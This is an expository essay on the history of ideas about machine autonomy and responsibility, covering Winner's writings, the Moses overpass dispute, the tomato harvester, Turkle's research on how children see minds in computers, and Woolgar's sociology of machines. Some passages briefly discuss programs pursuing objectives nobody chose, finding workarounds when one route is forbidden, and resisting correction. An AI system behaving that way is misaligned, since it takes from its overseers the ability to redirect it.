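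Such an aggregate can have an objective. If Congress cancels one mission, the agency proposes another, much as a program that searches for ways to shorten waits finds another method when the hospital forbids early discharge. Its choices tend to help it survive and grow, whether or not anyone adopted these as goals. It may also act on the people who could redirect it, since its staff already know them and how to influence them. Winner therefore saw danger in objectives that no one had chosen and in systems that resist correction. Critics in technology studies are commonly said to have seen no danger in a machine's objectives, but this is true of Winner only if "machine" means the hardware.

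Winner wrote that a lifelike machine contains "human life transferred into artifice". He discusses the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a defence computer takes over the economy and locks up its inventor. He thought such films were often vulgar, and that they wrongly show life arising in the machine by spontaneous generation. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, engineers record the movements of a machinist, Rudy Hertz, and a computer takes over his job. Hertz later watches a player piano in a bar and remarks that you can almost see a ghost playing it, much as his own recorded movements run the factory.

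Winner found the idea of autonomous technology first in myths and art, and later in the political theory of Karl Marx, who described the factory as a mechanical monster but insisted that a human master, the capitalist, controlled it. Ellul thought the master had become unnecessary, because anyone in charge would have to make the same choices. Marx locates the purpose in a class of people and Ellul locates it in methods that people can no longer refuse, so neither view gives the machine a purpose of its own.

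The idea of transferred life explains a recording of Rudy Hertz better than it explains Wiener's learning checkers program, whose tactics never belonged to its programmer. Winner quoted Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, answering Arthur Samuel's claim that a machine puts out only what someone has put in. Minsky agreed that a computer follows its instructions, but said that a programmer can set up an evolving program whose limits he does not know, and so lacks "full responsibility and credit" for the result. In a chapter on responsibility, Winner asked what would prevent such programs from doing harm, and presented Minsky's argument as one more reason why nobody would have to answer for that harm.

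### Excuses, and an abandoned creature

That chapter deals mostly with armies. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered general mobilisation, then changed his mind and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the attack in the west. A single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and there were forty corps. Moltke replied that the attack could not be halted. Winner took the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who also cites evidence that the army could have stopped. If she is right, the timetable could have been changed, and the Kaiser gave way because a general told him it couldn't and he didn't know enough to argue.

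Winner's other main example is the trial of Lieutenant William Calley for the killing of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley's lawyers said that he was a small part of a vast mechanism, while his superiors said that they could not know everything happening in the field. Closeness to the deed and distance from it both counted as excuses, Winner wrote, so everyone was safe "except the victims". In ordinary ethics, a driver who injures someone while swerving to avoid a speeding car has an excuse. Winner argued that everyone in a large technical system has such an excuse, because the system's structure places them all in circumstances that seem to mitigate blame.

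In the last chapter, Winner argued that people are still responsible, using Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, a novel he thought Hollywood had badly misread. The novel has no criminal brain or crazed assistant. Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life and runs out of the room in fright. When the creature comes to find him, smiling and holding out a hand, Victor flees again. Left alone, the creature learns to speak by listening to a family in a cottage, and reads *Paradise Lost*. Two years later he meets Victor in the Alps and asks for a place among human beings or, failing that, a companion. Victor agrees to build one but tears her apart before she is finished, and the creature eventually kills Victor's bride.

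Winner read *Frankenstein* as a story about "things that have been created but not in a context of sufficient care". On this reading, Victor was at fault more for neglecting how the creature would live among people, and then trying to forget it, than for making it. Winner thought modern societies treated technology the same way, and he saw a reason in technology itself, since people want a device so that they can stop thinking about a task, and then stop thinking about the device as well.

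Winner holds the maker answerable even after the creature begins to act for himself, which excuses like Calley's would not allow. But his account of the creature's aims is incomplete. Shelley's creature bargains, threatens, and kills when he doesn't get what he wants. Winner treats his aims as claims on Victor, and care as the way to meet them. Care would work here because the creature wants company, which a decent maker could have given him. It would do little for a program that ranked plans by waiting time alone, unless that care included changing the program's objective. Victor worries that the companion might refuse to honour a promise made before she existed, which is close to asking whether a new agent will share the aims of an old one. Winner reports the worry, but calls the destruction of the companion an act of violence.

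In the same chapter, Winner argued that technology is already a form of legislation, an idea that connects the book to his later work. He wrote that most reformers think technology needs legislation. In his view, roads and factories shape people's conduct for generations, much as laws do. Societies adopt these "laws" without debate, as if the delegates to the constitutional convention of 1787 had slept through it. He called this sleepwalking rather than determinism.

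### Designs that settle a dispute

In April 1979 Winner and Weizenbaum attended a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to plan an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. According to the transcript in *Daedalus*'s *Modern Technology* (1980), Weizenbaum complained that American culture's weak values left it "disastrously vulnerable to technology". In his contribution to the issue, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner argued that the political qualities of technology could be studied one object at a time.

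Winner defined "politics" as arrangements of power and authority among people, and the activities that take place within them. He knew that the title "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" would sound silly, since politics is usually thought to belong to people and not to things. Yet enthusiasts had credited the telephone, television and nuclear power with spreading democracy, and he later called the same hope about computers "mythinformation". Winner rejected the determinist view that technology develops by an internal logic and then moulds society to fit. But he also thought social scientists were too quick to explain a machine entirely by the interests behind it, an approach that implies it makes no difference what people build.

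In the first of Winner's two kinds of case, a design settles a dispute. The most famous example is the set of some two hundred overpasses over Long Island's parkways, a few of which leave only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to his biographer Robert Caro, Robert Moses, who directed New York's public works for decades, had them built low to discourage buses, which stood twelve feet tall. White families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, the public park Moses was proudest of, but poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, could not get there by parkway. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Winner wrote that the overpasses would keep excluding them long after Moses and his political allies had gone.

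The second example comes from the historian Robert Ozanne. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about half a million dollars on pneumatic moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. He was fighting the iron moulders' union and wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men", and unskilled men could run the new machines. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then the union was gone.

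Moses and McCormick each had a purpose, and each can be held responsible for it. Winner added that artifacts can also have political effects that nobody intended. In the 1970s, disabled Americans pointed out how many buses, buildings and pavements kept them out of public life. Hardly any designer had meant to exclude them, and most had never thought about it.

### The tomato harvester

Of these cases, the mechanical tomato harvester is the hardest to assign blame for. Researchers at the University of California worked on it from the late 1940s. In one pass down a row, it cuts the plants, shakes off the fruit and, in later models, sorts it electronically. Because the machine handled tomatoes roughly, the researchers also bred tougher ones that tasted worse, which is an example of reverse adaptation.

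The tomato harvester cut costs by $5 to $7 a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000. That price works out to about $1 a ton over 50,000 tons of tomatoes and $50 a ton over 1,000, so small growers could not use it profitably. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600, while production rose substantially. By the late 1970s, according to an estimate Winner cites, mechanisation had eliminated about 32,000 jobs.

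William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, stated explicitly that the inventors had not meant to concentrate the industry. Winner agreed, and wrote that in such cases we should say "the technological deck has been stacked" beforehand, rather than that someone intended to harm somebody else. For decades, agricultural research at America's public universities had tended to favour large farming businesses. The researchers, growers and corporations each did something that looked reasonable, and the same people kept benefiting.

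The harm therefore has a direction even though it has no culprit. The direction comes from people in laboratories and boardrooms, who choose which problems to fund. If the state banned the harvester, the machine would stand idle and would not look for another way to put pickers out of work. The process resembles the hospital whose programmers keep every patch that shortens the average wait. Nobody had to want sick people sent home or 3,400 growers put out of business.

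The legal aid organisation California Rural Legal Assistance sued the university on behalf of farmworkers and others, arguing that it spent public money on research that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting this argument would end all research with any practical use. The plaintiffs sought to hold a public institution responsible for a pattern in its own decisions and did not need to accuse any engineer of malice, an approach roughly in line with Winner's analysis.

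Winner distinguished between deciding whether to adopt a technology at all and deciding what features it should have once it is accepted. The electronic sorters added later to the tomato harvester, for example, shifted the balance of wealth and power again. He thought people have the most freedom when a technology is first introduced. After that, investment and habit make the early choices harder to change each year.

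### Technologies that need a chain of command

A different designer could have built higher bridges or a smaller harvester. Winner called his second kind of case inherently political technologies. These require, or are strongly compatible with, a particular arrangement of power regardless of their detailed design. If such technologies exist, the important decision is whether to have them at all.

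The boldest statement Winner found came from Friedrich Engels, who wrote "On Authority" in 1872 against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. Engels argued that even if workers owned the cotton mill after a revolution, the spinning would still have to follow the steam engine, so people would have to arrive at fixed hours and obey the person in charge. He thought the machinery of a big factory was "much more despotic" than the small capitalists had ever been, and he drew the same conclusion from railways and ships at sea. Winner noticed that this seems to contradict Marx's *Capital*, in which modern industry eventually removes the need for such hierarchies.

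Claims of this kind vary in strength. The stronger claim is that a technology *requires* a social arrangement, as a car requires wheels to move. The weaker claim is that a technology is *compatible with* an arrangement, meaning only that the two go well together. Supporters of solar power usually made the weaker claim, that small local installations suit self-governing communities. They did not claim that solar power could not be used under a dictatorship. The claims also differ in scope. Engels was talking about authority inside the factory, while the solar supporters were talking about the society around the panels.

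Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular political arrangement is the atom bomb. He argued that because the bomb is so lethal, any kind of government that owns it must keep it under a rigid chain of command, closed to unpredictable influences. He added that democracies must try to stop the habits of that chain of command from spreading into the rest of public life.

Even for technologies that Winner called "inherently political", the social arrangement required depends on people's aims. A bomb needs a strict chain of command if its owners want it to explode only on their orders. A spinning mill needs fixed hours if people want a steady supply of thread. Winner acknowledged this by calling the necessity practical rather than logical, and the same analysis applies to every item on his list. In each case, the arrangement follows from people's purpose and from physical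 properties of the object that they can't easily change. Calling the bomb inherently political therefore doesn't mean that it wants anything, and Winner never suggested that it did.

In practice, it is hard to tell a requirement from a habit. The historian Alfred Chandler had argued that running railways safely demanded large managerial hierarchies, since the traditional family firm could not cope. Winner agreed that big systems and central management go together, but he pointed to worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and assembly teams in Sweden as possible exceptions. He left the question open and worried more that claims of necessity end discussions too early. For example, someone who proposes that workers share in decisions is told that this is "no way to run a railroad". Moltke's answer to the Kaiser was also a claim of necessity.

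Winner used plutonium as an example of how a technology's requirements can spread beyond the technology itself. If uranium ran short, power companies might recycle plutonium from their reactors, and thieves might try to steal it. Winner thought that workers and ordinary citizens could then face background checks, wiretaps and informers. Russell Ayres, who studied the legal consequences, predicted pressure to remove the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive, and thought that after a theft the case for turning the country upside down would be overwhelming. In the 1986 version of the essay, Winner concedes that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense when people make and maintain the systems. He nevertheless calls supporters of nuclear power "dead wrong" to think that better reactor design could remove its social effects. The concession weakens this charge to a claim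 about pressure, which can be strong but still be resisted. France has used recycled plutonium in power reactors since the 1980s without suspending its courts or elections.

Winner concluded that both kinds of case exist and can occur within a single system. Circumstances also matter, since a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but the same ship at the dock needs only a caretaker.

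### The argument over the bridges

Readers remembered the bridges more than anything else in the essay. In *Do Politics have Artefacts*, the German sociologist Joerges (1999) called the story a parable that scholars had handed down until it was almost beyond question, and argued that it "turns out to be counterfactual" (contrary to fact). The paper opens with a former student assistant who had retold the story in a leading journal. In the retelling, Moses becomes a famous architect and the parkways gain "Autobahn bridges".

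The story contains three claims, and each could be false even if the others are true. The first is that the bridges are low, which anyone can measure. The second is that Moses wanted them low to keep buses out, for which the evidence is Caro's biography. The third is that the bridges kept poor and Black people from the beaches, which is true only if higher bridges would have let them in. This claim is the weakest, because regulations already barred buses from the parkways and buses could reach the shore by other roads. If Moses excluded people by regulation and by his veto of the railway, he used ordinary political means that social scientists already knew how to study, and the case would support the view that Winner wanted to correct.

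The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper answered in the same issue of *Social Studies of Science*. Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, counted the story among the "urban legends" of their field and proposed ambivalence in place of Winner's politics. On this view, the bridges' physical form does not by itself determine their political effects, and the same bridges can support more than one account. Their disagreement with Winner predated this exchange, since in 1993 he had attacked scholars who explain technologies by how people interpret them. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, complained that they had misread him too, because he had never set out to disprove Winner's account of Moses. He was writing about how scholars use such stories to argue about whether buildings can control people.

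Part of the bridge story may still be true. An official can repeal a regulation quickly, but rebuilding two hundred overpasses takes years. If the state had later opened the parkways to buses, the bridges would have started to matter. The planner Lee Koppleman seems to have had this in mind when he told Caro that Moses had made sure buses would never use the parkways. On this reading, the bridges were a backup rather than the main barrier, but the reading still depends on Caro being right about why Moses wanted them low.

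The other cases rest on separate evidence. McCormick's machines helped to break a union, but the city's police were also repressing the labour movement, so it is hard to say how much the machines contributed. The tomato harvester's effects do not depend on anyone's motives. The inaccessible buildings are the best answer to Woolgar and Cooper, because a flight of steps stops a wheelchair however people describe it.

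The example of the bridges probably spread so widely because it gave readers a villain. The harvester and the steps have no villain, so it takes more work to find out who is responsible for them. Somebody has to trace which research a university pays for, or which users an architect's drawings leave out, and then persuade an institution to accept blame for something none of its members meant to do.

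## Turkle and the study of how people see minds in computers, 1980–1996

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT, was interested in the computer, a machine whose effects depend a good deal on what people think. She had just studied how Freud's ideas spread in France among people who had never visited a psychoanalyst. At MIT she heard programmers explain that a chess program advanced its king because it felt threatened, and heard a computer scientist hold off interruptions at dinner by saying he had to "clear his buffer".

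In *Computer as Rorschach*, Turkle (1980) compared the computer to the inkblots of the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in an ambiguous shape and a psychologist treats their answers as clues to their concerns. She argued that it is hard to say what a computer is. An aeroplane can be compared to a bird because both fly, but hardly anything besides a computer computes. A computer need not even be electrical, since people had built them from Tinkertoys. Turkle likened an engineer's insistence that a chess computer only adds numbers to saying that Picasso created *Guernica* by painting. With no other familiar object to compare it to, people compare the computer to themselves, and she concluded that teaching them what computers "really are" would not stop them.

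This overstates the difficulty. Someone can say that the chess computer tries out sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best score. That description is more useful than "it adds" and doesn't credit the machine with feelings. It also includes the program's objective, which talk of addition or of a threatened king leaves out.

In *The Second Self*, Turkle (1984) called the computer an evocative object, one that provokes people to think about themselves, life and mind. She compared it to the Wild Child of Aveyron, a boy who walked out of the French woods in 1800 unable to speak. Although he never told anyone what human nature was like without society, people argued about it for years because of him. Turkle thought the computer could have the same effect whether or not AI ever succeeded.

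### Who she studied

Turkle's research for the book took six years and included interviews with more than 400 people, about half of them children. She took a carton of electronic toys to beaches, schools and day-care centres, and recorded what children said when they encountered the toys. In 1978 she sent a questionnaire to 300 owners of home computers in New England, and 95 replied. She eventually interviewed 90 owners, along with 24 AI scientists, students and young researchers, most of them at MIT. She also spent time among the hackers, virtuoso programmers who often worked through the night.

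Most of the adults in the book had made computers a large part of their lives, and Turkle chose them because they showed a tendency strongly. Her portraits therefore show what relationships with a computer were possible around 1980, but not how common each kind was, though she did count cases in one group of children.

### Does Merlin know it is cheating?

Merlin was a hand-held toy that played tic-tac-toe perfectly most of the time, but its makers had programmed it to make occasional mistakes, so moves that beat it once usually failed the next time. Robert, aged seven, watched a friend win, copied the moves and only tied. He called Merlin a "cheating machine", said that anything that cheats is alive, and threw it into the sand. Craig, six, told him that Merlin didn't know if it cheated. Greg, eight, said Merlin was smart enough to make the right noises but didn't really know when it had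 lost. Jenny, also six, told Greg that "knowing is part of cheating."

In the 1920s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had asked children which things are alive. Young children said clouds and rivers are alive because they move. Somewhat older children counted only things that seem to move by themselves, and at eleven or twelve they settled on plants and animals. The children on the beach argued about what Merlin knew and intended, and hardly mentioned movement.

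To find out how general this was, Turkle asked 88 children aged four to fourteen to sort pictures into "alive" and "not alive", gave them toys to play with, and asked for their reasons. For ordinary objects, 68 per cent gave physical reasons such as movement and 11 per cent gave psychological ones. For computers and computer toys, 17 per cent gave physical reasons and 67 per cent psychological ones. Some children gave psychological reasons even for a toy that moved, unlike Merlin, which sits still. Two boys of five and eight thought Big Trak, a toy tank that drove along whatever route a child had programmed, was alive because it remembered.

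Children with computer experience gave psychological reasons more often than those without it, so novelty alone does not explain such reasons. Of the 25 children who had a computer or computer toy at home or had used one at school for a term, 92 per cent gave psychological reasons, compared with 57 per cent of the 63 who had never used one. The experienced children may have been older, and Turkle reports such reasons from 78 per cent of children over eight and 62 per cent of those eight or under. But even if every experienced child had been over eight and every newcomer eight or under, age would account for only 16 points of the 35-point gap. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only 25 children were experienced.

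Children's ideas about cheating also changed with age. Four- to six-year-olds mostly talked about bodies. One said Merlin couldn't cheat because it had no eyes, and a classmate replied that it had tiny ones you couldn't see. Half of the seven- and eight-year-olds judged by what the toy did, such as pressing a button while nobody was looking. Most children aged nine and over judged by its state of mind. Jeff, aged ten, explained that if Merlin's batteries ran low and it took two turns by accident, that wouldn't be cheating, because it wouldn't know. These proportions come from just 25 children who brought up cheating themselves.

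Not all the children who credited Merlin with a mind thought it was alive. Tucker, six, was sure that it cheated when he left the room, and threatened to hate it. When Turkle asked him whether it was alive, he answered at once, "No. It's the batteries." She thought his might be the first generation to separate being conscious from being alive. Older children usually accepted that computers could think but said only people had feelings. Of the 32 children who volunteered an opinion on how computers differ from people, 88 per cent of those over eight mentioned feelings, compared with 20 per cent of the younger ones. This answer worried Turkle, though many adults find it comforting. She feared that children who separated thought from feeling would end up with a cold idea of thought and a sentimental idea of feeling.

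### The toy that would not turn off

Speak and Spell, a talking toy that taught spelling, had a "Say it" mode in which it pronounced ten words for a child to repeat. In the first version sold in America, the program did not check the off button until all ten were finished. The manufacturer would have had to replace the chip to correct the mistake, and did not. Laura, six, pressed "Off" several times, then every button she could cover with both hands, and panicked. Paul, seven, turned the toy over and took out the batteries. Other children gathered and took turns "killing the Speak and Spell", shrieking with delight, and then put the batteries back to revive it.

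Turkle compared the episode to the science-fiction story of a machine out of control, and it must have looked that way to a six-year-old. Speak and Spell seemed defiant because its program lacked a check, not because it was trying to finish its list. It fell silent when Paul removed the batteries, and it would have done nothing to get around someone who stopped it another way.

Merlin is the better candidate for a machine with an objective. When a child blocks the square that would complete its row, it usually plays another square that still avoids defeat, much as the hospital's bed program looks for another way to shorten waits. But Merlin's objective is very limited, and a fixed table of replies could produce the same play. Laura began switching Merlin off between games, apparently to weaken it, and it did nothing to stop her because it had no way to connect the switch with losing.

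So of the two toys, only the one without an objective seemed to resist being turned off. The children's reactions were reasonable given what they could see, but were little help in telling which toy had an objective. To find out, someone would have had to read the programs or try blocking each toy in several ways. Turkle wrote that her own concern was how theories of mind as program capture the popular imagination, not whether they are true.

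### Programmers and their programs

Adults projected too, though they more often argued about control than about life. Turkle described two programmers. X, a former hacker, liked huge systems that were almost out of control, and dreamed of walking up to any program and making it do what he wanted with a quick fix. Y spent his days on a small part of an industrial data system and felt like "a cog". At home he built a small computer and documented every line, because there he could control the whole job. Many hobbyists were like Y, and some imagined a society in which ordinary people would likewise understand how things work and depend less on big government and big corporations.

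This feeling of control could mislead them. Turkle followed 25 college students through their first programming course, and about half came to see the computer as a giant calculator. When they discussed large programs that nobody could safely change, several dismissed the problem with the slogan "garbage in, garbage out". Their own programs were short enough to correct in an afternoon. Turkle, like Weizenbaum, was thinking of large patchwork programs, which she called autonomous because nobody dared to change them. She traced much of the trouble to organisations, for instance to programmers with little commitment to the agency they worked for.

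People can therefore see too little in a machine, as the students did when they assumed that a large program is just a small one with more lines. They can also see too much, as a child who thinks Merlin is mean probably does.

Some AI researchers noticed that a program could contain a tendency its makers knew nothing about. Richard Greenblatt, a hacker at MIT, had written a chess program called MacHack, which was supposed to pick its seven best moves for closer study. For about a year it picked the six best and the worst. Nobody noticed, because the closer study always rejected the worst move. Marvin Minsky compared this to a self-destructive impulse that a censor keeps out of consciousness, and asked how anyone would detect "such a demon" in a large, complex program. Turkle saw the remark as an example of AI researchers translating Freud into their own terms. The question is also a good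 practical one. MacHack's worst move was only a bug, but a program might also contain an unwanted objective that another part of it usually keeps in check, and its users would have no reason to suspect it.

The fear that machines have purposes of their own does appear in the book. Turkle ends her chapter on hackers with the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim, who had treated a boy who believed that machines ran him. Bettelheim asked whether machines still serve human purposes or are "working away for their own ends". Turkle presents this as an anxiety of the age and uses it to explain why hackers make other people uneasy. Gary Drescher, a graduate student at MIT, expected that people would one day build conscious machines and then want to pull the plug on any that disagreed with them. He wanted rules to protect the machines. Turkle records these hopes and fears with care but does not try to judge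 whether a machine could come to have ends that nobody had given it.

### "The computer fouled up"

Turkle took a firmer position on responsibility. Jean, an airline ticket agent, often had to face passengers with reservations on a plane that was already full. The airline had programmed its computer to overbook flights, on the assumption that some people wouldn't turn up. When everyone did, Jean told the passengers, "The computer fouled up." Turkle decided that this wasn't just a manner of speaking. Jean knew that people gave the computer the schedules and the rules, "but then it uses its own mind".

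Blaming the computer let Jean sympathise with the passengers without criticising her employer or a colleague. Turkle called this a "conscience-calming collusion" with the customer. The computer had done exactly what the airline wanted, which was to fill its planes, even if that meant leaving some passengers at the gate. The My Lai excuses that Winner discussed depended on a large organisation in which everyone could blame someone else, whereas Jean could blame a machine that would never dispute the accusation.

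Turkle heard the same move from people who knew far more about computers. At a symposium on computers and society, one professional described a lift whose computer reads your badge and refuses to take you to the fifth floor. Another worried that video games would teach violence. She replied that somebody had decided who may visit the fifth floor, and that Americans had talked about killing in much the same way during the Vietnam War. She thought complaints about computers and privacy were a "smokescreen", because organisations had violated privacy long before they had computers.

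Turkle's account of projection makes this harder to correct. If people see minds in computers because of what computers are like, teaching Jean to program won't stop her from blaming a computer. Requiring the airline to tell passengers that it had oversold the flight on purpose might help more.

The makers of computers also encouraged the habit. Joerges (1989), in *Romancing the Machine*, described software that calls itself "I" and its user "you" as clever ventriloquism by its producers. He admired Turkle's fieldwork, but warned social scientists against turning the metaphors of the people they study into theory. Turkle's own material supports his point about ventriloquism. After the success of the robot R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, toy companies hurried to give their products ingratiating noises, but they could not fully control how children heard them. Merlin's makers meant the sound it made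 after beating a child to express sympathy, but Alex, six, heard it as gloating.

### From programming to simulation

By the time of *Life on the Screen* (1995), fewer people wrote their own programs. In the earlier book, a thirteen-year-old called Deborah had built a small world of drawings in which every turn was a multiple of thirty degrees, and she understood it completely because she had made the rule. In the later one, Tim, also thirteen, played SimLife, a commercial game about designing ecosystems. He didn't mind not knowing how it worked, and told Turkle that he didn't expect to understand all of it any time soon, so he just played. The internet had also let people try out other selves with strangers, under invented names. Turkle (2004) later described the change as one from Rorschach to "identity workshop".

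AI had moved in the same direction. In *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?*, Turkle recalls the rise of connectionist models, in which a mind emerges from the interaction of many simple parts. Being told that a computer does only what someone programmed it to do is less reassuring with these models, because nobody programs their behaviour directly.

The move to simulation matters more than the play with identity for the question of who is responsible. In her introduction to the twentieth-anniversary edition of *The Second Self*, Turkle noted that SimCity, a game about running a city, often gives players the impression that higher taxes cause riots. Its designers could have written it so that higher taxes improved health and productivity. Unlike Jean, who had a manager she could have blamed, a player who has never written a program is unlikely to think of this and may take a designer's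 assumption for a fact about cities.

### Politeness to computers

People may treat machines differently from how they describe them in interviews. At Stanford, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves ran experiments on how people treat computers. They took findings from social psychology about how people behave towards one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the findings still held. Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber presented the first results in *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), and Reeves and Nass gathered many more in *The Media Equation* (1996).

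The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People rate someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had 30 people complete a task with a computer and then rate its performance. One group answered on the same computer, another on an identical computer, and the rest on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it higher ratings, and their ratings varied less. A second experiment, with 30 more people and computers that spoke, had the same result. The full report, *Are People Polite to Computers?*, appeared in 1999.

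Participants in these studies generally denied that they would be polite to a computer, and Nass thought they were sincere. In his view, they applied a social habit without thinking because the machine used language and took turns. The experiments thus show that people can treat a computer as a person while sincerely saying it isn't one, which Turkle's interviews could not show. The ELIZA users she described did the same thing more deliberately, by avoiding questions that would make the program talk nonsense.

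The original politeness experiment had only about ten people in each group, so it needed repeating. In 2009 Laura Hoffmann and colleagues had 63 people talk for ten minutes with Max, an animated figure on a screen. People rated Max more kindly when he asked the questions than when they filled in a paper form in front of him. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original experiment with desktop computers and found no politeness effect. Her article, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. That is plausible, but the replication could also have failed because the original result was partly luck.

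Chatbots give people much more to respond to than the computers Turkle studied. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, reports on surveys of 3,500 American adults from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five believed that some existing AI system was sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, and about two-thirds saw at least some possibility that it had experiences. More frequent users were more inclined to say so. Turkle similarly found that children talked more about the minds of computers once they knew them well, though people may use ChatGPT more often because they sense a mind in it.

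Surveys like these measure what people attribute to a program. They are useful because people who think a chatbot has feelings may trust it more or blame it instead of the company that runs it. But they are a poor guide to a program's objectives. The hospital's bed program would probably score close to zero with any sample of the public, since all it prints is a list of names each morning.

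## Woolgar's sociology of machines, 1985–1991

Turkle recorded where people draw the line between minds and machines, while Steve Woolgar of Brunel University asked why they draw one and who benefits from it. He worked in the sociology of scientific knowledge, a school that had grown up in Edinburgh and Bath and looks for social causes of true and false beliefs alike. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and Bruno Latour had described a hormone laboratory as a place where people turn traces from instruments into written statements and try to persuade other scientists of them. In the 1980s Woolgar took a similar approach to AI.

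### Who needs the line

Woolgar (1985), in *Why not a Sociology of Machines?*, surveyed the discussion of AI and expert systems. Participants disagreed widely about how much the field had achieved, but they talked a great deal about progress and had a narrow idea of what sociologists could contribute. Woolgar argued that the discussion rested on a few sharp contrasts, above all between human and machine. Enthusiasts claim that a program has crossed the line between the two and sceptics deny that any program can, but both assume that the line exists and stays fixed.

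Sociology rests on what Woolgar called a central axiom, that there is something distinctively social about human behaviour. Alan Wolfe defended a version of it in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1991. According to The Washington Spectator, he argued that machines cannot act in ambiguous situations, whereas people can interpret them, and that this capacity is central to intelligence. Wolfe may have been right, but a sociologist who argues this is also marking out what belongs to sociology. Woolgar thought AI was a good occasion to examine the axiom instead of repeating it.

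Woolgar also thought the line helped certain people in AI sell their systems. In passages that Joerges quotes at length, he calls them "highly effective salespersons". He says they present the expert system as a special kind of object and themselves as the only people competent to speak for it, so everyone else has to defer to them. A hospital that wanted to know what its bed program could do would have to ask the vendor. Woolgar concluded that sociologists who accept the line uncritically are going along with the sales pitch.

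This is a good reason to be suspicious of the line, but it doesn't show that the line is in the wrong place. Medical suppliers, for example, make money from a real difference between sterile and dirty instruments.

### Three kinds of study

One kind of "sociology of machines" would study AI researchers, including how they win grants and build careers. Woolgar thought this would reveal little about the programs they make.

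A sociologist could instead study how designers, buyers and users come to call a program intelligent or refuse to. This approach, which was usual among Woolgar's colleagues, treats the program as a social artifact. Woolgar objected that it treats only humans as doing the constructing, and so assumes the distinction between humans and machines that it is supposed to examine.

A bolder option was to study the machines themselves. Woolgar saw "no difficulties of principle" in applying standard sociological methods to them, and thought this would seem bizarre only to people who wouldn't grant that intelligent machines have human intelligence. But he wasn't satisfied with this either, because someone would first have to decide which machines are enough like people to qualify. He proposed studying "expert machines and machine experts" together as one community, and wondered whether the same could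 be done with bicycles, missiles and food processors.

These projects need different evidence. A researcher has to listen to nurses to learn whether they think the bed program is clever, but has to run the program to learn what it does when the hospital forbids early discharge. Woolgar blurs this difference when he writes of a single community, and his own later studies were mostly about attribution. Other social scientists have since taken up the bolder idea. Lindgren and Holmström, in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, call for seeing technological and human actors as social actors on equal terms. By contrast, Collins, a sociologist at Bath in the 1980s, set out to show that computers will not be able to mimic people until they are embedded in social life.

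### Intelligence as whatever comes next

Woolgar's best case for studying attribution is in "Reconstructing Man and Machine", his chapter in *The social construction of technological systems*, a 1987 collection edited by Bijker, Hughes and Pinch. He noticed that no success completes the AI project. Vaux (1999), in *Social and Epistemological Bases of Technology Transfer*, quotes his remark that a successful display of intelligence "occasions the redefinition of what, after all, is to count as intelligence". People name a task they think requires intelligence, and somebody writes a program that does it. Once they see how the program works, the task looks mechanical, and they look for intelligence in some other task that no program can do yet.

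Janet Vaux, who wrote her thesis under Woolgar, found that AI researchers had noticed this too. The British researcher Donald Michie and his co-author imagined a critic who agrees that reading and summarising a newspaper takes intelligence. When shown a program that does this, the critic studies it at the blackboard and withdraws the word "intelligence". Michie and his co-author quoted Larry Tesler's saying that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet" to show that researchers could never satisfy such critics. Vaux remembered people in the AI industry using the same saying to express doubts about academic projects.

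Marvin Minsky made the pattern part of his account of intelligence. In 1959 he suggested that people call a performance intelligent partly because they can't yet explain it. His later example was SAINT, a program that James Slagle wrote around 1960 to solve college calculus problems. Minsky wrote that once Slagle had shown how to solve the problems, they no longer seemed to need so much intelligence, and one wondered why students took so long to learn. Vaux points out that Minsky's version could end in principle, since people could eventually explain everything the mind does. Woolgar's version has no end, because there is always another task.

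Sociologists of science use "interpretive flexibility" to mean that one finding or device can support several accounts. The word "intelligence" is clearly flexible in this way, but people sometimes have good reasons to redefine it. A person who learns how SAINT works learns that much of calculus can be done by searching systematically through standard methods. If Michie's newspaper program had simply printed the headlines, the critic would have been right to change his mind. Woolgar's school explains good and bad reasons in the same way. This keeps investigators from assuming that the winner of an argument deserved to win, but a hospital deciding whether to trust a program needs to know which reasons were good.

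The redefinition also changes only what people call the program. Deciding that a program is "only calculating" adds no information about what it is searching for. SAINT replaced a hard integral with easier ones and tried another route when one failed, and it still did so after people stopped being impressed.

In *Representation, Cognition and Self* (1989), Woolgar suggested that arguments about what AI can do become so heated because they are also arguments about what human beings are. When a machine takes over one ability, people often claim another as uniquely human, as Turkle's older children did when they said that computers could think but only people had feelings. Woolgar thought this had rarely calmed anybody. People had been alarmed when machines took over mechanical skills, in the period when Samuel Butler published *Erewhon* (1872), which parodied the fear of machines. Woolgar also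 criticised his own discipline's reliance on the word "social". If everything is social, he wrote, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and he and Latour had already suggested giving it up. The sociology of machines therefore didn't require him to show that machines are social in some special sense.

### A computer and its users

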